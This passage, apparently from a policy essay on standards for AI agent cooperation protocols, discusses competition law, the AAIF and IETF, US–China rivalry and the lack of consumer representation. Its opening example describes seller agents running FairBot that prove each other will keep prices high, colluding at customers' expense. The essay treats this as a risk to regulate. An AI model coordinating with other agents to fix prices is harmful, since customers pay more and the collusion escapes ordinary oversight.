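Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma at their customers' expense. If both let FairBot set their prices, each program could prove that the other would keep its price high, and the companies would not have to speak to each other. Suppose high prices raise each seller's payoff from 1 to 3 and cost their customers 5 in total. The protocol has worked as designed, but the customers have lost more than the 4 that the sellers gained together.

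Competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers. Courts might not treat two companies' separate decisions to deploy FairBot as an agreement, but a written standard that both companies helped to draft would be much easier to challenge in court. A shared message format carries little legal risk, but a shared rule for dividing gains carries more, even if it applies only between buyers and sellers. If every seller's agent insists on 60 percent of the gains, a customer can no longer find one that would have accepted 30 percent.

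The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a standard as usually safe under competition law if everyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and anyone can use it on fair terms. Keeping adoption voluntary is awkward for an authority on cooperation protocols, which needs some means of enforcement. One solution is to let developers choose whether to adopt the standard, but penalize those who falsely claim to follow it.

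Guidance from competition regulators would help, because the parts of a cooperation protocol carry different risks. Regulators could approve a template, a fallback for failed negotiations and a test method, and exclude rules that sellers could use to coordinate prices. Until regulators issue that guidance, companies would be safer drafting the standard in an open body with published minutes than in private talks.

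### The United States and China

All eight companies with guaranteed seats on the AAIF's board are American, and no more Platinum places are available. Chinese companies can still take part at lower levels. Huawei and Lenovo joined as Gold members in February 2026, and Ant Group followed in October, the same month Alibaba contributed its project. Chinese companies have more influence at the IETF, where employees of Huawei, China Mobile and Alibaba presented much of the case for agentproto with colleagues from Nokia and Cisco. Huawei and China Mobile also backed the discovery proposal, as did Nokia, Deutsche Telekom and the US company Infoblox, according to Forkast.

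Engineers from both countries therefore already work on the same documents. Governments are a greater obstacle. One stated aim of NIST's initiative is US leadership in international standards bodies, and Chinese officials are unlikely to consider a standard neutral if it serves that aim.

Two rival standards would be harmful. If 60 percent of agents used one and 40 percent used the other, 48 percent of random encounters would be between agents with different standards. The true share would be lower, because companies trade more within their own region, but encounters between regions might well be the most dangerous. The two sides could limit the harm by agreeing on just a fallback and a way for agents to signal which standard they use. The IETF is a better place for that agreement than a foundation in which one country's companies hold the guaranteed seats.

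### Who speaks for users

The people whose payoffs depend on a protocol have little say in any of these bodies. TechIntelPro reports that Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, joined the AAIF in 2026. Consumer Reports is an Associate, so it has no vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member, so a nonprofit that can afford Gold membership can help elect a board member. The IETF is free to join in principle, but taking part requires expertise and time, which companies pay their employees to provide.

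Users can't easily protect themselves by complaining. In Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as people with the stronger agent did. A shopper whose agent always accepts the smaller share might never find out. A standards body could require every proposal to include separate average payoffs for buyers, sellers and users of cheaper agents. It could also give consumer groups a vote on the default division of gains and leave message formats to engineers.

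Some affected parties can't help set the standard. The customers in the pricing example are not a party to the sellers' protocol, and some companies that will build agents five years from now don't exist yet. Regulators can represent the customers by reviewing a standard before it takes effect. A fixed review date gives future companies a chance to change the rules.
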